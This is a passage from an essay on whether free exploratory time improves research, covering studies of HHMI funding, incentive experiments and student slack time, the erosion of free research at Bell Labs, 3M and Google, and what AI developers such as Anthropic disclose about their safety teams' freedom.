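Individual success stories have the same problem. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. It worked, the next reviewers wrote "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* but warn that it may be atypical. Capecchi said that without good data in time, his funding would have ended and nobody would be discussing the work. Scientists who took the same risk and failed are much harder to find.

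Measuring what freedom added would require knowing what the same people would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so economists compare people who were similar to begin with or randomly assign people to different conditions.

### Long funding for elite biologists

Azoulay and colleagues compared NIH grants with the more generous funding of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit. The institute typically appoints scientists for five years and renews most of them at least once. It funds "people, not projects", so scientists can abandon an idea that isn't working and start another. If the institute ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other money. An ordinary NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a project the scientist described in advance. The money stops if the agency doesn't renew the grant.

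The institute's reviews were lenient at first. It dropped about 15 percent of its scientists at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second. Scientists who had published more were clearly more likely to survive the second review but no more likely to survive the first. This part of the analysis included only 71 scientists, so it could have missed a modest effect at the first review.

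The main comparison was between 73 scientists the institute appointed from 1993 to 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on grants. Before appointment, the Hughes scientists had published an average of 8.5 papers among the most cited 1 percent in the life sciences, compared with 3.7 for the prizewinners. Simply comparing the groups' later records would therefore give the institute credit for talent its scientists already had.

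To make the groups more comparable, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from earlier papers, funding, field and other characteristics, then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled Hughes scientists. They also compared the change in each group's output instead of its level, so that scientists who had always been more productive would not distort the result. They left out 49 people who had no reasonable match in the other group.

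By this method, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, of papers in the most cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and of papers in the most cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. A simpler comparison of changes, without the weighting, gives an increase of about 44 percent for the most cited papers. The two groups had similar records for three years after appointment, and the gap opened only after four or five, so an early evaluation would have missed the effect.

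Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because if the institute had merely picked rising stars, they should have failed less often. The scientists' topics changed too, with their papers using newer keywords and overlapping less with their earlier work.

NIH reviewers gave worse scores to the grant applications that Hughes scientists still submitted. Azoulay and colleagues suspect the reviewers were discouraging exploration, but admit that scientists with Hughes money may have put less effort into their applications.

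However, along with freedom, the Hughes scientists got a long horizon, detailed advice from eminent reviewers and a lot more money. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The selection panels may also have been good at picking people who were about to branch out anyway. The study therefore supports the whole package, for scientists who were already outstanding. A lab that copied the freedom without the money or the reviewers would be trying something different.

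### An experiment with lemonade

Random assignment keeps differences in talent from biasing the comparison. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had volunteers at Harvard Business School run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. The volunteers chose the stand's location, its prices, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that had worked well in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else.

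The most profitable location was outside a school, but only with a very different recipe. The manager had sold sour green lemonade at a high price, but the children wanted sweet pink lemonade at a low one. Anyone who moved there was likely to lose money before finding this out.

Ederer and Manso varied only how they paid people. They put between 46 and 78 people in each group and paid them in an invented currency, the franc, worth one US cent.

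| Contract | Payment | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | People at the best location at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs per period | 60% | 60% |
| Pay for performance | Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration | Half of the profits from periods 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration with threat of dismissal | The same, but the game ended after period 10 if profits were below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
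| Exploration with severance pay | The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone dismissed | 59% | 65% |

People who earned a share of profits from the start mostly fine-tuned the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage could explore without losing pay, but they earned nothing extra for success, and many were careless. Only 55 percent of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent under the exploration contract. That contract also produced the highest average profit over all 20 periods, including the early ones when people were experimenting without losing pay.

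The threat of dismissal almost eliminated this advantage, and severance pay seemed to restore part of it. But the figures for the best location exclude people who were dismissed. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone at the halfway point, the benefit of severance pay was small enough to be due to chance.

A researcher with a free day that nobody ever asks about is most like the volunteers on a fixed wage. Those volunteers did better than people under constant pressure to perform, but worse than people who could fail early and still expected a reward for succeeding later. Some of them worked hard without any financial reason, and this should be more common in a lab that hires curious people than among paid volunteers. Still, the result gives some support to schemes in which someone eventually asks what came of the free time.

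Ederer and Manso designed the game so that exploration would be profitable. Their experiment shows that pay affects people's willingness to explore, but it cannot show whether a real lab has anything better to find. It also lasted about an hour, and participants earned an average of $24.

*Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to run the same game again with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026. The planned groups are the same size as the originals, so the new experiment could easily miss the true effect if it is much smaller than Ederer and Manso found.

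Some similar evidence comes from companies. According to Azoulay and colleagues, Josh Lerner and Julie Wulf found that corporate research heads with more long-term incentives in their pay ran labs with more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no apparent difference. But companies choose how to pay their research heads, and those that offer long-term rewards may be better at research for other reasons.

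### When assigned work pays too well

The lemonade sellers had only one job, but an engineer at 3M or Google had both assigned work that a manager could measure and ideas that nobody had asked for. *Incentives and Innovation* (Hellmann and Thiele, 2011) mathematically models the choice between the two. In the model, the company pays employees based on how well they do their assigned work. Only the employee can see an opportunity to innovate, and the employee and the company bargain over its value after the employee has pursued it.

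A simplified version needs five quantities:

- *y* is the value of a week's assigned work.
- *b* is the fraction of that value the employee receives as a bonus.
- *V* is the value of the innovation if it succeeds.
- *p* is its chance of success.
- *s* is the fraction of *V* that the employee can win by bargaining.

If the idea would also take a week, an employee who cares only about money will work on it when

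*s* × *p* × *V* > *b* × *y*.

The company and the employee together come out ahead whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *y*.

Suppose a week of assigned work is worth $10,000, and an idea has a 20 percent chance of being worth $100,000. The idea's expected value is $20,000, twice that of the assigned work. If the employee can bargain for 10 percent of an innovation's value, the idea offers an expected reward of $2,000. With a 10 percent bonus, the assigned work pays $1,000, so the employee pursues the idea. If the company raises the bonus to 25 percent, the assigned work pays $2,500 and the employee drops the idea. The company gets more diligence but loses $10,000 of expected value. At that bonus rate, the employee will ignore any idea with an expected value below $25,000.

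The employee's bargaining power depends partly on whether the innovation is useful to other companies. An improvement to 3M's own tape-cutting machines may be worth little to them, so its inventor can't credibly threaten to take it elsewhere. Hellmann and Thiele find that, for innovations like this, companies weaken the rewards for assigned work to encourage new ideas, but employees still pursue too few of them.

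The opposite happens when an employee can easily take an idea elsewhere, as Adobe's founders did when they left Xerox. If such an employee could bargain for 60 percent of an idea's value, they could expect $3,000 from an idea with an expected value of only $5,000, compared with $2,500 from assigned work worth $10,000. Companies then strengthen the rewards for assigned work, but employees still innovate too much. The model therefore doesn't imply that companies should always cut bonuses.

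Real researchers also care about interesting problems, which makes them more willing to innovate than this arithmetic suggests. But a company can discourage new ideas even without cash bonuses. Promotions that depend on meeting deadlines have much the same effect, as does a team's resentment at covering for an absent colleague.

A protected day changes the calculation only if a manager reduces the assigned work. The employee then gives up no bonus by exploring, so the right-hand side of the inequality falls to zero for those hours. Good ideas that were not worth losing a bonus over become worth trying, but so do ideas with almost no value.

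### What students do with a week off

Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018), in *Slack Time and Innovation*, found both effects among college students. They collected data on 165,410 American projects from 2009 to 2015 on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds creative and technical projects. They compared weeks when a top college in a city was on break with other weeks, allowing for differences between cities and changes over time.

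They assumed that a project's value is its quality multiplied by the effort put into it, and that effort costs less during a break. In their numerical example, effort costs twice as much in term time, and a project needs at least 3 units of it to be presentable. With 3 units, an idea of quality 2 is worth 6. That effort costs 9 in term time and 4.5 during a break, so a student develops the idea only during a break. An idea of quality 6 gets 3 units of effort in term time and 6 during a break, which raises its value from 18 to 36. Breaks should therefore produce more poor projects and more excellent ones.

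During college breaks, cities produced more projects that raised very little money and more that raised nearly the most, but fewer just above the bottom of the range. The evidence for a causal effect is fairly good. Breaks at leading engineering schools increased technology projects but not art projects, while breaks at art and design schools had the reverse effect, though less clearly. Students also posted more projects when snow unexpectedly closed their colleges.

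Agrawal and colleagues report that college breaks increased the number of projects posted by up to 45 percent, but the increase was closer to 6 percent in cities with a college on break. They get the 45 percent figure by dividing 0.024 extra projects per city per week by 0.052, the average for all cities, including many small places with no top college nearby. Cities with a college on break posted about 0.40 projects a week and would have posted about 0.37 without the break. They estimate that breaks added 458 projects a year, in a country with more than 4 million students at the colleges concerned.

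Free time may also have helped students finish projects more than it helped them think of new ones. In an earlier version of the study, Agrawal and colleagues argued that the extra time went into mundane tasks such as planning, administration and promotion. The snow days fit this explanation, since few people could invent a product and prepare a fundraising campaign for it in one day.

During breaks, complex Kickstarter projects were more likely to be run by teams, presumably because people with different skills were free at the same time. This favours arrangements like Atlassian's shared innovation week over separate free afternoons. In 2012 Kickstarter began requiring design and technology projects to show more evidence of preparation, including working prototypes of products. Afterwards, breaks brought a larger share of ambitious projects in those categories than in others. A modest entry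 requirement may therefore remove some of the weak projects that free time encourages without deterring people with ambitious ones.

This setting is very different from a research lab. The participants were mostly students, the measure of value was money from the public, and a college break frees whole days at a time. Agrawal and colleagues discuss company schemes only as illustrations, and they repeat the mistaken claim that Gmail came from 20 percent time.

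Too much slack might do harm. In 1996 Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati reported that innovation rises and then falls as an organisation's slack increases. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise the reasoning, people need some slack to try experiments that will probably fail, but with too much they stop choosing their projects carefully. That is plausible, but the shape of the curve doesn't show where the peak is, so a manager could use it to defend either adding or cutting free time.

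Extra money can have a similar effect. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Natividad of companies that suddenly had more to spend after unexpectedly successful projects. The companies started more projects and tried, without success, to imitate whatever had worked.

### Are bootleggers better researchers?

The most direct evidence from inside a company concerns time that researchers took without permission. *Going Underground* found that scientists and engineers at the pseudonymous company Neptune who did more of this bootlegging tended to have better records of innovation. Its explanation is that secrecy let them explore unfamiliar areas and postponed judgement of their ideas until they had something to show.

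The survey asked about bootlegging three years earlier, which makes it less likely that successful researchers had simply earned the right to hide things from their managers. But energetic, inventive people may both start more secret projects and invent more at work. People may also remember a secret project better if it succeeded.

Even at Neptune, bootlegging did not always help. The benefit was greater in units that were already innovative and where colleagues also bootlegged. While the company was making its research process more formal, people who increased their bootlegging were less likely to innovate. *Bootlegging and Individual Innovation Performance* (Huang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) also found an overall benefit, with gains for people who had both high creativity and high status. These employees are the most likely to have good ideas and to be able to pursue them without being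 stopped. The Hughes scientists were also an elite, so there is little reason to expect the same results from all employees.

This research is still thin. In a doctoral thesis, Masoudnia (2012) complained that most writers on bootlegging approved of it on the basis of one or a few case studies. De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025), in *The nature of underground innovation*, questioned whether all hidden projects fit the usual picture of employees pursuing the company's goals without its permission. If they don't, a survey that counts hours of secret work may be combining quite different activities.

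Making bootlegging official could also change its results. Someone who hides a project from senior managers takes a risk, and probably does so only for an idea that seems worth it. A company that openly gives everyone the same hours removes that risk, and with it a crude test of how much people believe in their ideas. If the company then reviews the projects early, it also removes the delay before review that may have made secrecy useful.

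### The missing test

The research supports tolerance of early failure, long horizons and some reward for eventual success. A fixed weekly share of time may provide none of these. An engineer with free Fridays can still lose a promotion because of their work from Monday to Thursday, and has no guarantee that the Fridays will continue for five years. The Hughes scientists controlled their whole research programmes and still took four or five years to pull ahead. If progress depends on total hours, four years of full-time research would take 20 years at one day a week. Some software ideas need only a few days, so a weekly share may suit them much better than biology.

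The studies also measured success in ways that a mission-driven lab might not accept. Azoulay and colleagues treat it as a good sign that Hughes scientists moved to new topics and that a wider range of journals cited them. The institute could welcome discoveries almost anywhere in biology. At a telephone company, the same change might mean that researchers were drifting away from work on telephones. None of the studies measured whether free time advanced the parent organisation's purpose.

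A lab could give free time to half its researchers at random, but important discoveries are so rare that the trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 2 percent of researchers make an important discovery in a normal year, and that free time raises this to 3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, the lab would need about 3,800 researcher-years with free time and the same number without. The research division at Bell Labs, with about 500 people, would have had to run the trial for about 15 years. A smaller trial could at least show whether researchers used the time and whether they tried unfamiliar problems.

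## Why did these arrangements erode?

Companies usually eroded free research by taking away the money, time or tolerance it depended on, and rarely by abolishing it outright. They had no good measure of what they were giving up. Bell Labs lost the monopoly that had paid for its research. 3M put its researchers under a quality programme designed for factories, and Google set its engineers productivity targets that left no time for a free day. More recently, Google has pooled its AI researchers and their computers to keep up with rivals.

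### Bell Labs after the monopoly

In 1984 a court order broke up AT&T's telephone system, creating seven regional operating companies, and AT&T had to compete for customers. Until then it had folded a "research tax" into every call and sale, as MIT Technology Review put it in a profile of Bell Labs from about 1998.

Research at Bell Labs declined gradually. AT&T divided itself into business units in 1989, and the biggest changes to the laboratory came in the early 1990s. Managers cut back robotics and areas of physics, such as superconductivity, that seemed unlikely to affect the business. They expanded software and networking from a fifth of the research to about half. When AT&T split again in 1996, Bell Labs went to Lucent, a new equipment company, but about a quarter of the researchers went to the new AT&T.

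About half of Lucent's researchers worked with business units on joint projects, which had milestones and timetables. Some moved temporarily into a business unit to help launch a product. Mervin Kelly had kept researchers out of development because he thought they would lose touch with their science.

MIT Technology Review nevertheless called this period a renaissance, and it had some evidence. The laboratory's main centre for long-range physical science had about 140 researchers, and nearly half of their work was aimed more than 20 years ahead. Alan Gelperin studied how slugs learn smells. Tony Tyson mapped dark matter, the invisible mass that astronomers infer from its gravity, a subject at least as remote from telephones as Karl Jansky's star noise. Both men also did applied work. Gelperin, for example, helped design an electronic nose so that automated checkouts could tell broccoli from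 lettuce. Tyson thought this pressure to be useful was healthy.

Bell Labs also led the world in citations to its physical science papers from 1990 to 1997, with nearly 19,000 to IBM's 13,020. But citation counts are slow to reflect change. Papers from the start of that period had the longest time to collect citations, and many must have reported work that began before the cuts. Meanwhile, scores of veteran researchers had quit, and so many went to the University of California, Santa Barbara that their old colleagues called it Bell Labs West.

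The revival didn't last. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the combined company disbanded materials science research and closed the laboratory's silicon foundry. In *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (Feder, 2008), former staff said that basic physics there was dead. One of them, Dick Slusher, had worked there for 41 years. For the first 30, the standard was "Do good physics". After that, management wanted researchers to see whether they could help the company, and finally to work on something that outsiders would fund. This made them dependent on outside funders, much as John Pierce had noticed decades earlier that Caltech professors depended on government agencies.

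Gee Rittenhouse, the vice president of research, replied that about 20 percent of his staff of 850, or about 170 people, still did undirected research. He and the physicists could both have been right, because a computer scientist who chooses her own problem in wireless networking is doing undirected research but not basic physics. But the research staff had fallen from about 1,300 a decade earlier, and Feder found that the remaining work was closely aligned with the business.

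The end of AT&T's telephone monopoly explains most of the erosion. The monopoly let AT&T count on still owning the network when slow research paid off. Lucent had no such assurance, however profitable it was. Lack of money was not the whole reason, since Lucent did not restore the old freedom even in 1998, when it was thriving and its shares had risen 430 percent in about two years. Discretionary research at the national laboratories has lasted much better, because their sponsors often cannot get the work done elsewhere.

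### Research that helped other companies

Other companies were retreating from basic science too. In 1988 about 10 percent of basic research papers in physics had an author from private industry, and by 2005 less than 3 percent did, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009). The number of such papers also fell. Companies can do research without publishing it, so these figures may exaggerate the decline. American businesses still had money for research, and in 2006 they spent $223 billion of their own funds on research and development, mostly on applied work and new products.

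Mark Cardillo, who directed a foundation for the chemical sciences, remembered the idea that "basic research didn't pay" sweeping through companies around 1990. Michael Lubell of the American Physical Society said the great laboratories belonged to monopolies or near-monopolies that did everything themselves, from the first experiment to the finished product, when the United States had most of the world's money and scientists. By 2009, he said, companies faced rivals everywhere and bought much of their technology from one another.

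Research can become unprofitable without getting any worse. Suppose a project costs $10 million and will eventually be worth $40 million to everyone who uses the results. A monopoly that can keep half of that value gets $20 million, a profit of $10 million. A company with competitors that can keep only a tenth gets $4 million and loses $6 million. The second company should refuse the project, even though society would gain $30 million from it.

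Federico Capasso, who once ran physical research at Bell Labs, made the same point when he told Feder that nobody should judge companies for giving up work beyond their business horizon. Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate who had also worked there, didn't know what Bell Labs could have done differently, but he called the change a great loss for the country. These views are compatible because whether a scheme was worthwhile depends on whose gains count. Xerox's shareholders and the founders of 3Com, for example, would have judged PARC differently.

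A company could also get ideas more cheaply from outside. By 2006 universities accounted for more than half of American spending on basic research, and the federal government supplied 59 percent of the money for such work. Arun Netravali, who ran research at Bell Labs under Lucent, wanted the laboratory to adopt outside technology faster. He still needed good scientists, partly because they kept the company in touch with university research, but that was not a reason to let all of them choose their own problems.

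Drug companies are the main exception. Cherry Murray, who had run the long-range physics group at Bell Labs, said that industry still invested heavily in basic research in the biosciences. She blamed the decline in physics on investors who wanted quick gains, but drug companies have impatient investors too. A likelier reason is that a patent can keep direct copies of a drug off the market for several years, while AT&T had to license the transistor to almost anyone who wanted it.

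### Six Sigma at 3M

3M had plenty of money and had never depended on a telephone monopoly. In December 2000 it chose James McNerney of General Electric as its first chief executive from outside the company. The board wanted a change because profits were erratic and the share price had moved less than 1 percent in three years while the rest of the stock market boomed (Hindo, 2007, *At 3M, A Struggle Between Efficiency And Creativity*). McNerney cut 8,000 jobs, about 11 percent of the workforce, and introduced a management method called Six Sigma.

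Six Sigma is meant to make a process so consistent that it produces no more than 3.4 defects in a million. Employees define a problem, measure it, analyse its causes, improve the process and control it so that the fault doesn't come back. This makes sense for a machine that coats tape, because the company knows what good tape is and wants every metre to be the same. In early research, the odd result is sometimes the valuable one, as it was with Spencer Silver's weak adhesive, which would have been a defect in a factory.

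3M also began formally reviewing inventions at each stage. Steven Boyd, a researcher there for 32 years, said that after a couple of months on a project he had to fill in a "red book" with scores of pages on possible uses, market size and likely manufacturing problems. Arthur Fry's sticky notes would have done poorly in such a review at that stage.

Neither Hindo nor Design News' *3M Shelves Six Sigma in R&D* reports that McNerney abolished the 15 percent rule. An engineer could presumably still start a project without asking, but had much less time to develop it before someone demanded a business case. Six Sigma also took up time. Larry Wendling, the head of 3M's corporate research laboratories, said some of his people were inventing Six Sigma projects just to meet their quota.

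Fry blamed Six Sigma for 3M's shortage of exciting new products. He called innovation "a numbers game" in which a company goes through 5,000 or 6,000 raw ideas to find one successful business, and he thought McNerney would have destroyed the company's culture if he had stayed much longer. A defender of Six Sigma could reply that having so many bad ideas makes it more important to reject them quickly. Fry's case therefore depends on managers being unable to tell early on which idea is good, as they were with the Post-it Note.

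The evidence of harm is weaker than many accounts suggest. Hindo reports that products less than five years old had fallen from a third of 3M's sales to a quarter. Wendling objected that this figure depends heavily on the mix of businesses, because electronics companies replace their products every few years while a new drug can take 10 or 15 years to develop. The timing also weakens the evidence. McNerney stayed only four and a half years, so many of the products launched under him must have come from research that began earlier. The last invention that Hindo considers a real breakthrough, the multilayer film for computer displays, came out before McNerney arrived.

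Wendling is the most convincing critic because he otherwise admired McNerney, who he said had done "a super job" on the company's finances. By contrast, Boyd and another outspoken critic, Michael Mucci, had both lost their jobs at 3M in 2004. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman studied 20 years of patents from other companies, in paint and photography. After these companies took up quality programmes, a much larger share of their patents built mainly on earlier work. That fits Fry's complaint, although companies may take up such programmes just when their technology is maturing and large advances are getting harder anyway.

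Defenders said the new process got inventions to market faster. They could also cite operating margins, which rose from 17 percent in 2001 to 23 percent in 2005, and profits, which grew by an average of 22 percent a year. But most of this is weak evidence about research. McNerney held research and development spending at around $1 billion a year throughout, and within about two years he cut spending on plant and equipment from $980 million to $677 million. A company can save money this way for several years before the lack of new products becomes noticeable. Even Ron Atkinson, the chairman of the American Society for Quality and a strong supporter of Six Sigma in product design, thought it unsuitable for pure research.

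McNerney left 3M for Boeing in 2005. His successor, George Buckley, released research scientists from their Six Sigma targets but kept the method in factories. He also raised research spending in 2007, by 20 percent according to Hindo and 11 percent according to Design News. The researchers kept the parts of Six Sigma they liked, such as statistical methods for planning experiments. 3M could reverse course quickly because it still had its laboratories and most of its people, whereas Bell Labs would have had to rebuild whole departments.

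### Google's tighter schedule

Google cut back 20 percent time without announcing the change. Larry Page took over as chief executive in 2011 and promised to put "more wood behind fewer arrows". That summer Google closed Google Labs, a public showcase for its experiments, many of which had begun in 20 percent time. Steve Jobs had advised Page to concentrate on a handful of products because Google was "all over the map", according to Dice, a technology careers site. Dice also reports that sometime in 2012 employees began to need a manager's permission to use 20 percent time.

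In August 2013, Quartz's *Google's "20% time," which brought you Gmail and AdSense* reported that the policy was "as good as dead". An anonymous former employee said that senior executives were strongly discouraging managers from approving any 20% time projects. Google judged managers on their teams' productivity, and its targets assumed that everyone spent all their time on their main job.

Google disagreed, and a spokesperson called the policy "alive and well", according to PhoneArena's *Google says 20% time is going strong, and Google Now is proof*. Matt Cutts, a manager and one of Google's first 100 employees, said that 20 percent projects usually paid off. His example, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts Defends Google's 20% Time* (2013), was public transport directions in Google Maps, which a product manager who worked on web spam had built up in his 20 percent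 time. This shows what the policy had once produced, but not that engineers could still do the same in 2013. Another Google employee said that nobody needed permission, and that one of the people complaining had worked there for only six months.

Quartz's *Google engineers insist 20% time is not dead* excerpts a discussion in which one engineer said 20 percent time was as good as dead, despite having used it for more than seven years without asking anyone. The engineer blamed Google's system for ranking performance, under which using the time had become "a losing move". Between 20 and 40 percent of the engineer's projects had produced real results, but Google generally didn't reward them. Getting any credit took as long as doing the work, so in practice a project needed 40 percent of the week.

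Hellmann and Thiele's model predicts this behaviour when a company rewards assigned work more heavily. However, anonymous posts can't show how many engineers felt this pressure, and managers differed a good deal. If only about a tenth of the staff were using the time when Laszlo Bock's department last checked, the tightening may have eliminated fewer hours of exploratory work than the headlines implied.

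Perhaps Google no longer needed its 20% time policy. Slashdot's *The Decline of '20% Time' at Google* summarises an Ars Technica article that made this argument. Before it went public, Google needed new ideas quickly to grow beyond search. By 2013 it had nearly 45,000 employees, a market value of $286 billion and many large products, and improving those products mattered more than adding new ones. Larry Page had also closed several weaker products, including Google Reader and Google Buzz.

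That is a good reason to launch fewer products, but a weaker reason to end engineers' experiments. Google Suggest and the Street View tricycle improved things Google already had, which is what a mature company should want. Google also had no reliable way to compare the results of side projects with those of assigned work, so it could not have known that the policy was no longer worthwhile.

Google kept exploring but handed more of the work to specialists. By 2013 a separate laboratory, Google X, was working on self-driving cars and computerised glasses. Google later revived Google Labs as a dedicated team, its head, Josh Woodward, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications*. In mid-2022 a small group there started on an app that answers questions about a user's own documents. *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025) recounts that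 the group built the first prototype in six weeks and that Google released it as NotebookLM in July 2023. This arrangement is closer to the research department at Bell Labs than to a free day for everyone. It gives a few people enough time to finish something, but an engineer on another team with a good idea has to persuade them to take it up.

Almost nobody, "Google included", still ran 20 percent time as a policy by 2026, according to joe.dev's *The new 20% time, minus the time* (2026), by an engineer who had joined Google about 20 years earlier. He thinks it died because the company got good at measuring output, so any time spent exploring put engineers behind schedule. This is one engineer's opinion, and the policy may have faded without a clear end because it never had written guidelines. He also describes a partial replacement. While an AI agent writes code for his assigned project,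 he works on a speculative idea in another window, without needing a manager's approval. But he has to keep switching back to check the agent's work, so he never gets a long stretch to think about one hard problem.

### The race to build Gemini

Google's early AI researchers had easy access to computers, which was more valuable than a free day. Oriol Vinyals joined the Google Brain team after his doctorate and worked with Jeff Dean on distillation, which trains a small AI model to reproduce what larger ones have learned. Geoffrey Hinton had tried the idea on a tiny set of images. To test it at scale, they trained 50 models on 300 million images and distilled them into one. When they ran out of computing power, Dean doubled their capacity by changing a number on an internal website. Vinyals told this story and said "I definitely miss that!" in a conversation transcribed in *Gemini co-leads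 on project origins and what's next* (The Transcript Desk, 2026).

After buying DeepMind in 2014, Google had two large AI research groups, DeepMind and Brain. Both were building general-purpose language models, and Dean argued in a half-page memo that it was silly to divide the ideas and the computers between them. In April 2023 Google merged them into what its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called "one focused team" (Fortune, 2023). Dean said the next year that the company could now pool its computing power for one large effort, its Gemini models, instead of "multiple fragmented efforts" (Fortune, 2024). Demis Hassabis, who led the combined group, later told Fortune (2026) that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two projects at the frontier.

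If a competitive model takes 60 percent of a company's computers, the company can't build two, even if it wants to support both teams. Individual experiments can also require scarcer resources. A 3M chemist who tried a strange recipe used a few hours and some cheap ingredients, but an AI researcher with a strange idea about large models may need machines that are also needed for the main product. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, said in the same conversation as Vinyals that AI research ten years earlier had been more academic and mostly about exploration, but now had to be "a focused operation".

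Google's research had also helped its competitors a great deal. Hassabis has said that about 90 percent of the modern AI industry rests on technology or discoveries from Brain and DeepMind. He was not a neutral judge and did not explain how he got the figure, but even a much smaller share would mean that Google had paid for research that helped its competitors.

At first the merger seemed to work. The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen by about 65 percent by the end of 2025, which Fortune credits largely to Gemini 3 and a popular image generator. But by August 2026, Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over and told staff to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according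 to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Hayden Field, a reporter interviewed in The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, thought Google was giving up some of its research focus to concentrate on products. As a result, she expected Google to return to the frontier from time to time, but always just behind companies that had invested more in long-term work. By contrast, Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, thought Google needed to catch up on coding, while Hassabis cared more about fundamental directions that mattered less in the current competition, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

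Google's own statements suggest the opposite. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Hassabis told staff that the company's fundamental research still led the world. A few months earlier, *Google Research 2025* (Matias, 2025) had listed "curiosity-driven" projects among the work of Google Research, a separate division. Neither statement gives the number of people or computers assigned to such work, so it is hard to tell how much of it has survived. The departures are not clear evidence either, because staff also complained of delayed models and a bitter internal fight over defence contracts, according to *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026).

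Dean left on the day Google announced the changes, though the company said the two moves were unconnected. He and several colleagues, including Vinyals, started Discovery Loop to speed up discoveries in machine learning and science. Dean told The New York Times that Discovery Loop might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which was harder at a public company like Google. Google has invested in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing, so Google, like Xerox with Documentum, may still profit from research it no longer manages.

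## Do safety teams at frontier AI developers have comparable freedom?

Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable AI models, employ safety teams to study how to keep those models from causing harm. Researchers on these teams seem to have a fair amount of informal latitude, but Anthropic's descriptions of its alignment research contain no rule like 3M's or Google's that reserves hours for exploratory work. In 2023, OpenAI instead pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling future AI, but the team it set up for that research reportedly received very little of the promised share.

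Most of the evidence comes from these two companies. Researchers at Meta, Microsoft or xAI may have more freedom or less.

### What Anthropic makes public

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Anthropic's alignment team develops ways to train Claude, the company's AI model, to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether the model stays that way in many circumstances. The company's page about the team does not explain who proposes projects, who approves them or whether anyone has time set aside for their own ideas.

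Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* covers a wide range of work, including tools for testing models automatically, a study of whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by behaving incoherently, and an argument that Claude is something like a character in an AI-generated story. But a list of finished work can't show which projects managers assigned and which ones researchers chose. People who made that guess from Google's list of products wrongly concluded that Gmail began as a project its developer chose, when it was in fact assigned.

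The blog does give exploratory work an outlet. The team uses it for research notes and early findings that it doesn't think deserve a full publication, so a researcher can share a small, odd result publicly without writing a paper. Publishing also fits Anthropic's stated strategy, which its *Core Views on AI Safety* sums up as "show, don't tell".

The Anthropic Fellows Program, which began in December 2024 as a pilot for AI safety, offers people outside the company several months of full-time research. Anthropic has advertised four-month places paying $3,850 for a 40-hour week, or about $65,000 in all. Fellows get far more research time than an employee would with one free day a week. But applicants choose among workstreams with their own mentors and research areas, so much of the direction is probably settled before a fellow arrives. The most similar postdoc positions at Los Alamos last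 three years.

Anthropic has also made a small public commitment to ambitious research. Since February 2026, its safety policy has required a roadmap of goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments." One goal was to launch "moonshot R&D" projects. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* recorded that the company had met this goal by selecting and starting work on two projects. Anthropic replaced that goal the same day with more detailed goals for the projects.

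These moonshots are more like the projects that directors choose at the national laboratories than a free day at Google. The company reserves some effort for work that may fail, but it selects the work and sets targets for it early.

Public goals can also take up time that researchers might have spent exploring. Another of Anthropic's goals involves testing its arguments that new models are safe, partly with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The company had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part because the work might not be finished in time for a model's release. A researcher who is late with a publicly graded goal is in much the same position as a Google engineer whose productivity target left no room for a side project. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, connects the timing of the goals to Anthropic's expectation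 that AI could automate research as soon as early 2027.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published a more explicit rule, a time limit on projects that start from curiosity. But this is one team's practice, and it doesn't entitle researchers elsewhere in the company to exploratory time.

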